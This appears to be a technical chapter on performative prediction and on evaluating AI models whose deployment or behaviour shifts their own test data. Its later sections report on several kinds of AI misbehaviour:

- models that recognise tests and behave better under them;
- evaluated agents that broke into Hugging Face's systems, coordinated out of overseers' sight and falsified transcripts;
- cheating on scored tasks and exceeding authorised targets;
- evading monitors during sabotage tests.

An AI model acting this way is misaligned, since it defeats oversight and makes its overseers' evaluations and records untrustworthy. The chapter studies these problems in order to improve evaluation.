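The guarantees so far concern fresh data from an unchanged population. Deploying a model can change the population, so an estimate that was exact before deployment can be wrong afterward. Suppose a bank tests a model for predicting loan defaults on so much past data that sampling error is negligible. The bank then charges higher interest to applicants the model rates as risky. The higher payments cause some of them to default, so the default rate in this group is higher than the past data suggested. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use a similar example in *Performative Prediction* and call such predictions performative because acting on them changes the outcome.

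### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues describe the population's reaction with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the population that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. Let ℓ(z; θ) be that model's loss on a data point z. The performative risk is the model's average loss after the population has reacted:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ)

Changing θ changes both the model and the data that determine its loss. To separate the two effects, let R(θ, θ′) be the average loss of model θ′ on the population that model θ produces. The performative risk is then R(θ, θ), and there are two ways for a model to be best:

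- A model θ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the population that θ produces.
- A model θ is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, where each model faces the population that it produces itself.

Repeated risk minimisation is the formal name for retraining. After each deployment, the developer collects data from the new population and deploys the model with the lowest loss on that data. A model is stable if this procedure returns it unchanged.

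### A tutoring program

Suppose a tutoring program sets θ units of practice a week. Each unit brings a student a benefit z, and the effort costs the student θ²/2. The loss is the cost minus the benefit:

ℓ(z; θ) = θ²/2 − θz

With more practice, students learn to use the program better, so z has mean 1 + 0.25θ. On a population where the mean of z is m, the loss is lowest at θ = m. Retraining from θ = 0 therefore gives 1, 1.25, 1.3125 and so on, approaching 4/3, the solution of θ = 1 + 0.25θ. The performative risk is θ²/2 − θ(1 + 0.25θ) = θ²/4 − θ, which is lowest at θ = 2.

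| Deployed θ | Mean of z after deployment | Actual loss | Best θ for that population | Loss of that θ on that population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.500 |
| 1 | 1.25 | −0.750 | 1.25 | −0.781 |
| 1.25 | 1.3125 | −0.859 | 1.3125 | −0.861 |
| 4/3 | 4/3 | −0.889 | 4/3 | −0.889 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −1.000 | 1.5 | −1.125 |

An evaluator who draws a new sample after each deployment measures the deployed model's loss correctly in every row. The last column shows the evaluator's forecast for the next model, which can be wrong. After the deployment of θ = 0, the evaluator forecasts a loss of −0.500 for θ = 1, but the actual loss is −0.750.

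At the stable point, θ = 4/3, the forecast matches the result, and fresh samples give no reason to change the model. They also don't show that θ = 2 would be better. On the population that θ = 4/3 produces, a model with θ = 2 has a loss of −0.667, so it looks worse than the stable model, which has a loss of −0.889.

If the program already uses the optimum, a developer who draws fresh samples will find a reason to replace it. On the current students, θ = 1.5 would have a loss of −1.125, compared with −1.000 for the optimum. After the switch, students practise less and benefit less from each unit, and the loss rises to −0.938. Always choosing the best model for the current population would lead the developer away from the optimum and back to 4/3.

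The retraining path alone is not enough to determine whether the stable point is optimal. Suppose the loss were half the squared error, (θ − z)²/2. This differs from the tutoring loss only by z²/2, which is the same for every candidate on a given population, so retraining would follow the same path. But if deployment shifted only the mean of z, 4/3 would be optimal as well as stable.

### Why retraining converges

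Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the population reacts weakly enough. Three quantities matter, and β and γ have new meanings here:

- The strength of the shift, s, limits the population's reaction. If two models are a distance d apart, their populations are at most s·d apart. The distance between populations is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points must travel to turn one population into the other.
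- The smoothness, β, limits how fast the gradient of the loss with respect to θ changes as θ or z changes.
- The strong convexity, γ, is the least upward curvature of the loss as a function of θ.

If s < γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable point from any start. The argument compares two deployed models that are a distance d apart:

1. Their populations are at most s·d apart.
2. For any given candidate model, the average gradients on the two populations therefore differ by at most β·s·d.
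3. At the best model for one population, the average gradient on that population is zero, so on the other population it is at most β·s·d. Moving away from a minimum raises the gradient by at least γ per unit of distance. The best models for the two populations are therefore at most (sβ/γ)·d apart.

Step 3 assumes that the best model is not at the edge of the permitted range, but the full proof also covers the case where it is. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between two models by at most sβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, the sequence of models settles at a single point. In the tutoring example, β and γ are both 1 and the factor is 0.25. The sequence settles at 4/3, and its distance from that point falls from 4/3 to 1/3, 1/12 and 1/48.

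When s exceeds γ/β, retraining may fail to converge to a stable point even when one exists. If the mean of z were 1 − 1.5θ, the stable point would be 0.4, but retraining from 0 would give 1, −0.5, 1.75 and −1.625, with ever wider swings. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that including data from earlier deployments makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems. In this example, training on the two most recent populations together is enough. Starting from 0 and 1, the next models are 0.25, 0.06, 0.77, 0.38, 0.14 and 0.61, and the swings die out around 0.4.

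However, no efficient method is likely to work in general. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that once sβ/γ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. The result requires models with many parameters, but it holds even when the loss is quadratic and the population shifts linearly, as in the tutoring example.

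### How far a stable model can be from the optimum

Perdomo and colleagues also limit the distance d between a stable model θ_S and an optimal model θ_O. Let L be the most that the loss can change per unit change in z. The stable model is the best one for its own population, so by strong convexity θ_O does worse there by at least γd²/2. The optimal model has the lower performative risk, so

R(θ_S, θ_O) − R(θ_O, θ_O) ≥ γd²/2

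Both terms on the left are losses of the same model, θ_O, on populations at most s·d apart, so their difference is at most L·s·d. Therefore

d ≤ 2Ls/γ

If the tutoring program can set between 0 and 3 units of practice, L is 3 and the bound is 1.5, while the true distance is 2/3.

The bound can also be useless. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct problems in which retraining converges to the worst possible model. This happens with the tutoring loss if z equals 0.75θ and θ lies between −10 and 10. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so the models approach 0, even if the developer has unlimited fresh data in every round. The performative risk is −θ²/4, which is highest at 0 and lowest at the two ends of the range. The bound 2Ls/γ is 15 here, but every permitted model is within 10 of 0, so the bound rules none of them out.

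Miller and colleagues recommend estimating the distribution map first and then minimising the performative risk that the estimate predicts. In the tutoring example, deploying θ = 0 and θ = 1 gives means of 1 and 1.25. If the developer knows that the response is a straight line, these two points determine it, and the predicted optimum is 2. Estimating the slope as 0.30 instead of 0.25 would move the predicted optimum to 2.5, but even that model has a lower actual loss than the stable one.

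A developer should not always want a low performative risk. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, and its predictions push people towards the predicted outcome. Suppose that for one group the model predicts "yes" with probability 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. For a second group, the same probabilities apply to "no". At the stable point, θ = 0.25, the model predicts 75% and is right. At the optimum, θ = 1/3, it predicts 83% when the true figure is 77%. Its average squared error is still slightly lower at the optimum, 0.183 against 0.188, because its exaggerated predictions make people's outcomes more predictable.

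### Thresholds and mixtures of models

Many decisions use a cutoff, which can make the population change abruptly. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite public schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff receive extra help. The actual graduation rate jumps at the cutoff, so a tiny change in the model can greatly change some students' prospects, and no finite s can describe such a jump.

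In that case, there may be no stable model. Suppose a model predicts a number θ between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared error. The outcome is 1 if θ is at most 1/2 and 0 if θ is larger. Retraining then moves any θ of at most 1/2 to 1 and any larger θ to 0, so no θ is stable and repeated retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by letting the developer choose at random from a list of models at each deployment. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. They prove that any no-regret learning algorithm yields a nearly stable mixture, however the population reacts. The mixture gives equal probability to each model the algorithm has deployed. An algorithm has no regret if its total loss exceeds that of the best single model in hindsight by an amount that grows more slowly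 than the number of rounds.

Training on all the data so far, instead of only the latest, is one such algorithm for this loss. In the threshold example it produces the models 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, which cluster around the optimum, 1/2. But a stable mixture, like a stable model, is not always optimal.

### Populations with memory

People rarely adjust to a new model immediately. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the new population depend on the previous population as well as the deployed model. If the reaction is weak enough, the population settles into a fixed distribution when the same model stays in use. They define a model's long-run loss as its loss on this distribution.

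Suppose the tutoring program's students move only halfway to their new behaviour in each round. When the program goes from θ = 0 to θ = 1, the mean of z rises to 1.125 in the first round and only later approaches 1.25. Even with a fresh sample and the deployed model, an evaluator who samples after the first round finds a loss of −0.625 instead of the long-run −0.750, because the population has not settled. Retraining after every round still converges to θ = 4/3, but each round closes 37.5% of the remaining gap instead of 75%.

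Memory can also make retraining unstable. In an example by Brown and colleagues, the new mean is 1 + s·(old mean) + s·θ. Each retraining step is 2s times as large as the previous one, so the models converge only if s is below 1/2. For the same loss, the theorem for populations without memory guarantees convergence for any s below 1. The distance bound also grows to 2Ls/(γ(1 − s)).

The average can hide differences between groups that react at different speeds. Brown and colleagues simulated loan applicants by copying data on 18,357 people into three groups, which responded to the current model, the previous one and the one before that. In one setting, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds. Waiting for all groups to catch up before each retraining reduced the difference only to 2.09%.

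### Policies that change their environment

In reinforcement learning, a policy acts repeatedly, and its actions affect which states it reaches next. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) let the deployed policy also change the environment's rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A self-driving car, for instance, may change how pedestrians and other drivers behave.

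Stable and optimal policies can differ even with a single state. Suppose a policy chooses action *a* with probability θ and action *b* otherwise, where *a* gives a reward of 0.5 − 0.2θ and *b* gives 0.5 + 0.2θ. Always choosing *b* is stable and averages 0.5 per step. Choosing *a* with probability 0.25 averages 0.525, because it raises the reward for *b*. But under this policy *b* gives 0.55 and *a* gives only 0.45, so retraining would drop *a* and return the average to 0.5.

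Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the developer subtracts a large enough penalty from the reward. The penalty is λ/2 times the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the squared discounted visit count. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 (each step counts 90% as much as the one before) and only the rewards reacting to the policy, with strength 0.01, the theorem requires a λ of about 76,000. By comparison, the total discounted reward is at most 10 if each reward is between 0 and 1. The guarantee therefore covers a policy that mostly spreads its visits evenly and hardly pursues the reward.

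*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that earlier work settled for stable policies, and seeks an algorithm that reaches an optimal one. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the known convergence results for optimal policies need additional regularity conditions. Mixtures can guarantee stability for predictions without any conditions, and he finds that they can also do so in reinforcement learning, but only in a weak sense.

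His counterexample is a chain of stages, each with a safe and a risky action. Suppose there are ten stages and the risky action ends the run 20% of the time. The environment responds to the deployed policy by making the same action safe at every stage, always the one that makes the policy do worse. The best defence is to mix two policies that choose almost at random, each slightly favouring a different action, so that each action is safe half the time. The run then survives each stage with probability 0.9, and all ten with probability 0.35.

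Switching to one fixed action at a single stage gains nothing, because the action is safe in half the runs and risky in the other half. The mixture is therefore locally stable, meaning that no adjustment looks worthwhile when each state is weighted by how often the deployed policies reach it. It is not globally stable, because a policy that switches at all ten stages would reach the later stages more often. That policy always survives in half the runs and survives with probability 0.11 in the others, for a much better average of 0.55. Mandal proves that no mixture is globally stable in this example, but a simple algorithm reaches local stability however the environment reacts.

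He also shows that global stability is approximately achievable if the transition probabilities stay within a narrow range. But with a discount factor of 0.9 and a range parameter of 0.01, the guarantee allows a gap of 9, when the largest possible total reward is 10.

### How this differs from adaptive data analysis

Suppose a developer scores a new model θ on a sample that dates from the time of an earlier model, θ_old. The error in that score, as an estimate of the new model's performative risk, has two parts:

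score on the sample − PR(θ) = (score on the sample − R(θ_old, θ)) + (R(θ_old, θ) − R(θ, θ))

Adaptive data analysis concerns the first bracket, the sampling error, in a setting where the query depends on the sample but the population stays fixed. The second bracket is the effect of the performative shift, where the population depends on the model. Its size is at most L·s times the distance between the two models, whatever the sample size. When the tutoring program goes from θ = 0 to θ = 1, the effect is 0.25 whether the evaluator has sampled a hundred students or a hundred million.

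Either error can occur without the other. A developer who chooses θ = 1 before seeing any data asks no adaptive questions, but the forecast is still off by 0.25. The majority-vote attack overfits to photographs that do not change in response to the model. Differential privacy does not reduce the second bracket, because the swapping argument replaces a data point with a fresh one from the same population, and the population after deployment does not exist yet. Sampling after deployment removes both errors for the deployed model, but both return if the developer reuses that sample to choose among a thousand successors.

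The people in the sample may react too. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider an app whose predictions influence both its existing users, who form the sample, and the wider public. In the worst case, existing users behave as predicted while the public does the opposite, so the model looks accurate on the sample but fails on the public. Rodemann and colleagues derive error bounds for cases where the sample reacts, the population reacts, or both do, and find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

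### Policies that choose which situations they meet

An AI agent can influence its own test data even if nobody reacts to it. Suppose a customer-service agent resolves 95% of easy requests and 60% of hard ones, and a fifth of all requests are hard. It resolves 88% of requests if it handles them all, but 95% of those it keeps if it passes the hard ones to human staff.

Such an agent fits the definitions if D(θ) is the distribution of the requests it keeps, but it can then lower its performative risk by handing off hard requests. The evaluator can instead define the population as all incoming requests and treat a handoff as part of the agent's output. If customers do not change what they ask, this population is fixed, and the ordinary theory applies to the agent's average score per incoming request. However, the evaluator then has to run each new version from the start of each request, because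 records of an earlier version cover only the situations that version reached. If customers learn what the agent handles well and ask accordingly, redefining the population no longer helps.

The convergence theorem is harder to apply to such a policy than the definitions, because it requires the population to change smoothly with θ. If an agent takes one route when a parameter is below 0.5 and another when it is above, changing the parameter from 0.499 to 0.501 can make the agent face entirely different situations. Randomised choices remove the jump, but small differences accumulate over long tasks. If a change in the parameters adds a 1% chance of leaving the usual path at each step, 63% of runs will have left it after 100 steps.

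Neural networks add further difficulties. Distance between parameters is a poor measure of difference in behaviour, and the loss is generally not convex in the parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes the population depend on the model's predictions rather than its parameters. This suits a classifier whose predictions change gradually, but a small change in one output can still lead an agent into a different situation.

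Farina and Perdomo's mixtures do not require smoothness, but they compare models only on data that the deployed models produced. For an agent, those data leave out the situations that a different policy would have reached, which were the source of the problem in the chain of ten stages. To learn how a very different policy would perform, an evaluator has to deploy it or test it in an environment that reacts as the real one would. The test samples describe real use only if the policy behaves the same way in the test as it does after deployment.

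## Policies that recognise the test or reach the evaluator

A system that can tell a test from real use may pass any number of fresh test scenarios and misbehave afterwards, even if nobody in the population reacts to its deployment. Let P_test be the distribution of inputs in the test, P_use the distribution in real use, and q(x) the probability that the policy misbehaves on input x. The error in a measured rate of misbehaviour has two parts:

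measured rate − rate in use = (measured rate − average of q over P_test) + (average of q over P_test − average of q over P_use)

The first bracket is the sampling error. The second is a form of evaluator bias and does not depend on the number of scenarios. Because q lies between 0 and 1, its size is at most the total variation distance between the two distributions:

TV = max over sets A of inputs of ( P_use(A) − P_test(A) )

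A policy reaches this limit if it misbehaves on exactly those inputs that are more likely in use than in the test.

Suppose 90% of test scenarios contain some sign of artificiality that appears in only 5% of real tasks. A policy never misbehaves when it sees the sign, and misbehaves 20% of the time otherwise. It therefore misbehaves in 2% of test scenarios and 19% of real tasks. With 1,000 scenarios, the 95% margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality is 4.3 percentage points. A million scenarios reduce it to 0.14 points, but the interval still surrounds the test rate of 2%.

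An evaluator who knew the sign could correct the estimate. The policy fails in 20% of the scenarios without the sign, and 95% of real tasks lack it, so the corrected failure rate is 19%. More scenarios would make this correction more precise. But if every scenario contains the sign, the policy behaves like a harmless one on every possible test input, so no test result can distinguish the two.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

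Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. One way to measure it is to count how often the model's output mentions being tested. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for developers, found such remarks in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in tests for scheming, as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recount in *EvalDetectBench* (2026). Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that reasoning about grading became more common across training checkpoints related to OpenAI's o3.

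These counts omit cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They computed a direction in each model's internal activity from 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They then used this direction to separate questions in an honesty benchmark from real users' prompts. The AUROC, which is the probability that a random benchmark question gets a more test-like score than a random real prompt, exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of every model, where 0.5 is chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty questions gave no hint of awareness. Benchmark questions also differ from ordinary chat in topic and style, so the direction may partly track those differences.

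Li and colleagues showed 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked up to five two-choice questions about where each one came from. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that identified it as an evaluation. The AUROC for distinguishing evaluations from real use with these scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6.

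The AUROC of a policy's judgement about whether it is being tested gives a lower bound on the gap in behaviour it could produce by acting on that judgement. Let J be the largest difference, over all cutoffs, between the share of tests and the share of real cases that score above the cutoff. The AUROC is then at most 1 − (1 − J)²/2, so an AUROC of 0.89 requires J to be at least 0.53. A policy that always misbehaved below that cutoff and never above it would misbehave at least 53 percentage points more often in real use than in tests. For an AUROC of 0.76, the lower bound is 31 points.

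Models may use much less of this ability in practice. A model in the middle of a task has less information than a finished transcript contains, and it may never reason about whether it is being tested. Li and colleagues also had to rely on public collections of real conversations. The identity of the model that wrote a conversation explained 11% of the variation in scores, so models may partly have been recognising the writing style of particular models.

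### What awareness does to behaviour

Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested to see whether that awareness affects its behaviour. Some kinds of misbehaviour rose modestly, especially misuse and cooperation with harmful standing instructions, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. This suggests that ordinary tests understate those behaviours. But wondering whether a request is a test may also help the model spot misuse, in which case suppressing the thought would impair that ability.

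In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. It reported that Mythos 5's awareness was also significant but not always put into words, and introduced more detailed measurements. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge rates it from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means that signs of awareness connect to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 32% of transcripts received such ratings for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers cannot correct the measured rates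 of misbehaviour for this effect.

Two comparisons from November 2026 do measure a difference in behaviour, but in opposite directions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with an obvious illicit shortcut, with or without an opening line announcing a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work covers a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

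Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared six models' results on a test of respecting warnings with their conduct in similar real programming tasks. As Infobae reported in *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. The purpose they guessed seems to have mattered more than whether they noticed the test. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The test and real tasks were only approximately matched, and easier scenarios may have led to both better guesses and better conduct. Still, an evaluator cannot assume that a model will do better on a test it recognises, and the total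 variation bound limits only the size of the gap between test and real results, not its direction.

Apollo Research faced this problem with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra mentioned evaluation far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the publication Transformer, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to issue any assessment of a frontier model for the same reason.

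A clean test record can be much weaker evidence of good behaviour when a model recognises tests. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real cases. If it recognised no tests, its chance of a clean record over 100 scenarios would be about 0.003%. If it recognised 95% of the scenarios as tests and behaved well in those, the chance would be 61%, so a clean record would do little to rule such a model out.

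### Agents that went after the scorer

The theory also assumes that the analyst learns about the sample only through the mechanism's answers. Bertran and colleagues deliberately dropped this assumption by letting agents open the validation data. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating violated it on their own. While taking ExploitGym, an automatically scored benchmark of hacking skill, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

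*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a six-day investigation on OpenAI's premises by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They report that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The investigators judged that the agents seemed mainly interested in understanding how the scorer worked, and less in stealing answer keys.

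This motive matters for the theory because it affects which kind of error results. An agent with stolen answers overfits to one set of tasks, which inflates the sampling error, and testing it on fresh tasks would reveal this. An agent that understands a scorer's weaknesses can exploit evaluator bias, even on fresh tasks, for as long as the same scorer marks them.

Communication also makes the evaluation's average less certain, because it can correlate the agents' results. If the results of 1,200 agents had a pairwise correlation of only 0.1, their average would be as uncertain as that of about ten independent agents. The evaluators could not fully trust their records either. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined, though always on a small scale. Every guarantee based on counting possible transcripts assumes that the transcript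 accurately records what the analyst received.

### One model, three time horizons

Evaluators who notice rule-breaking still have to decide how to score it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the evaluation environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

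Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of a given length, solving 30 honestly, failing 30 and cheating on 40. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are excluded and 70% if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon may therefore be shorter than, equal to or longer than the length of those tasks. The table shows this example beside METR's estimates for Sol.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | Sol's estimated horizon | 95% interval |
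|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 70% | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

Each scoring rule defines a different query with its own population value. Adaptive data analysis can bound the sampling error of any of these queries but gives no reason to prefer one. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves within the rules of the task, and may understate what it could do if it stopped cheating. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

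METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR said it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer such faults, since they might have learned to evade detection. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Either better alignment or better recognition of the test would produce this result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

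### Strategic developers who keep to the rules

Some models of evaluation account for self-interest but not for unauthorised access to the evaluator. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues study a developer who trains for whatever the evaluator rewards. The evaluator has tests for only some of the tasks that matter to society. If it publishes a fixed list of tests, the developer has no reason to work on anything else.

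The remedy is to score the model on one task drawn at random from a private list. The developer then trains for its own beliefs about what the list may contain, which can include tasks that the evaluator has never thought of. If μ gives each task's importance to society and π the developer's beliefs, the loss to society is at most

4B · TV(μ, π)

where B is the largest difference in performance between two models on any task. The same distance that measured how recognisable a test is here measures how far the developer's beliefs are from society's needs.

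Over repeated rounds, the developer learns what is on the list. In one version, the developer knows all F tasks and starts with the right beliefs, and the evaluator reveals k tasks in each of t rounds. The bound on the loss becomes 4B·kt/(kt + F). With 400 tasks and four revealed per round, it exceeds B after 34 rounds and is then uninformative, because the loss can never be greater than B. Revealing fewer tasks per round slows the developer's learning but makes scores noisier. Truong and colleagues show that an evaluator can restore the incentive over time by finding neglected tasks, for instance through users' complaints, and adding them to the list.

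They distinguish this problem from overfitting to a fixed data set, because a developer can specialise in the tested tasks even if each test has unlimited examples. But they assume that the developer learns only from what the evaluator reveals, and that each model performs a given task equally well in the test and in use. Randomising the tasks would not help against a policy that recognises all of them as tests.

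### Which repairs the theory supports

After the incident, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and monitoring of complete runs, including the models' written reasoning. If isolation closes the unauthorised channels, limits on feedback such as the Ladder or one-bit answers regain their guarantees. The theorems assume isolation, so they cannot show that a particular system achieves it.

Limiting feedback may also give a policy fewer chances to learn the signs of a test during training, but it cannot remove what the policy has learned elsewhere. Heidari and colleagues found that two models separated test prompts from ordinary ones before any fine-tuning.

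Making tests more realistic aims to reduce the second bracket directly. If the total variation distance between test and deployment were 2%, no policy, however capable, could produce a gap of more than two points. But a detector's failure to tell the two apart does not prove that they are close. OpenAI has also found that scenarios that seem realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Small differences at each step can also add up over long tasks.

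Another option is to measure behaviour in real use, where the inputs come from P_use by definition. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's deployed work for signs of misalignment. This avoids the mismatch between test and use, but a monitor is also an evaluator, and it can miss some misaligned behaviour. In OpenAI's adversarial tests, Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage.
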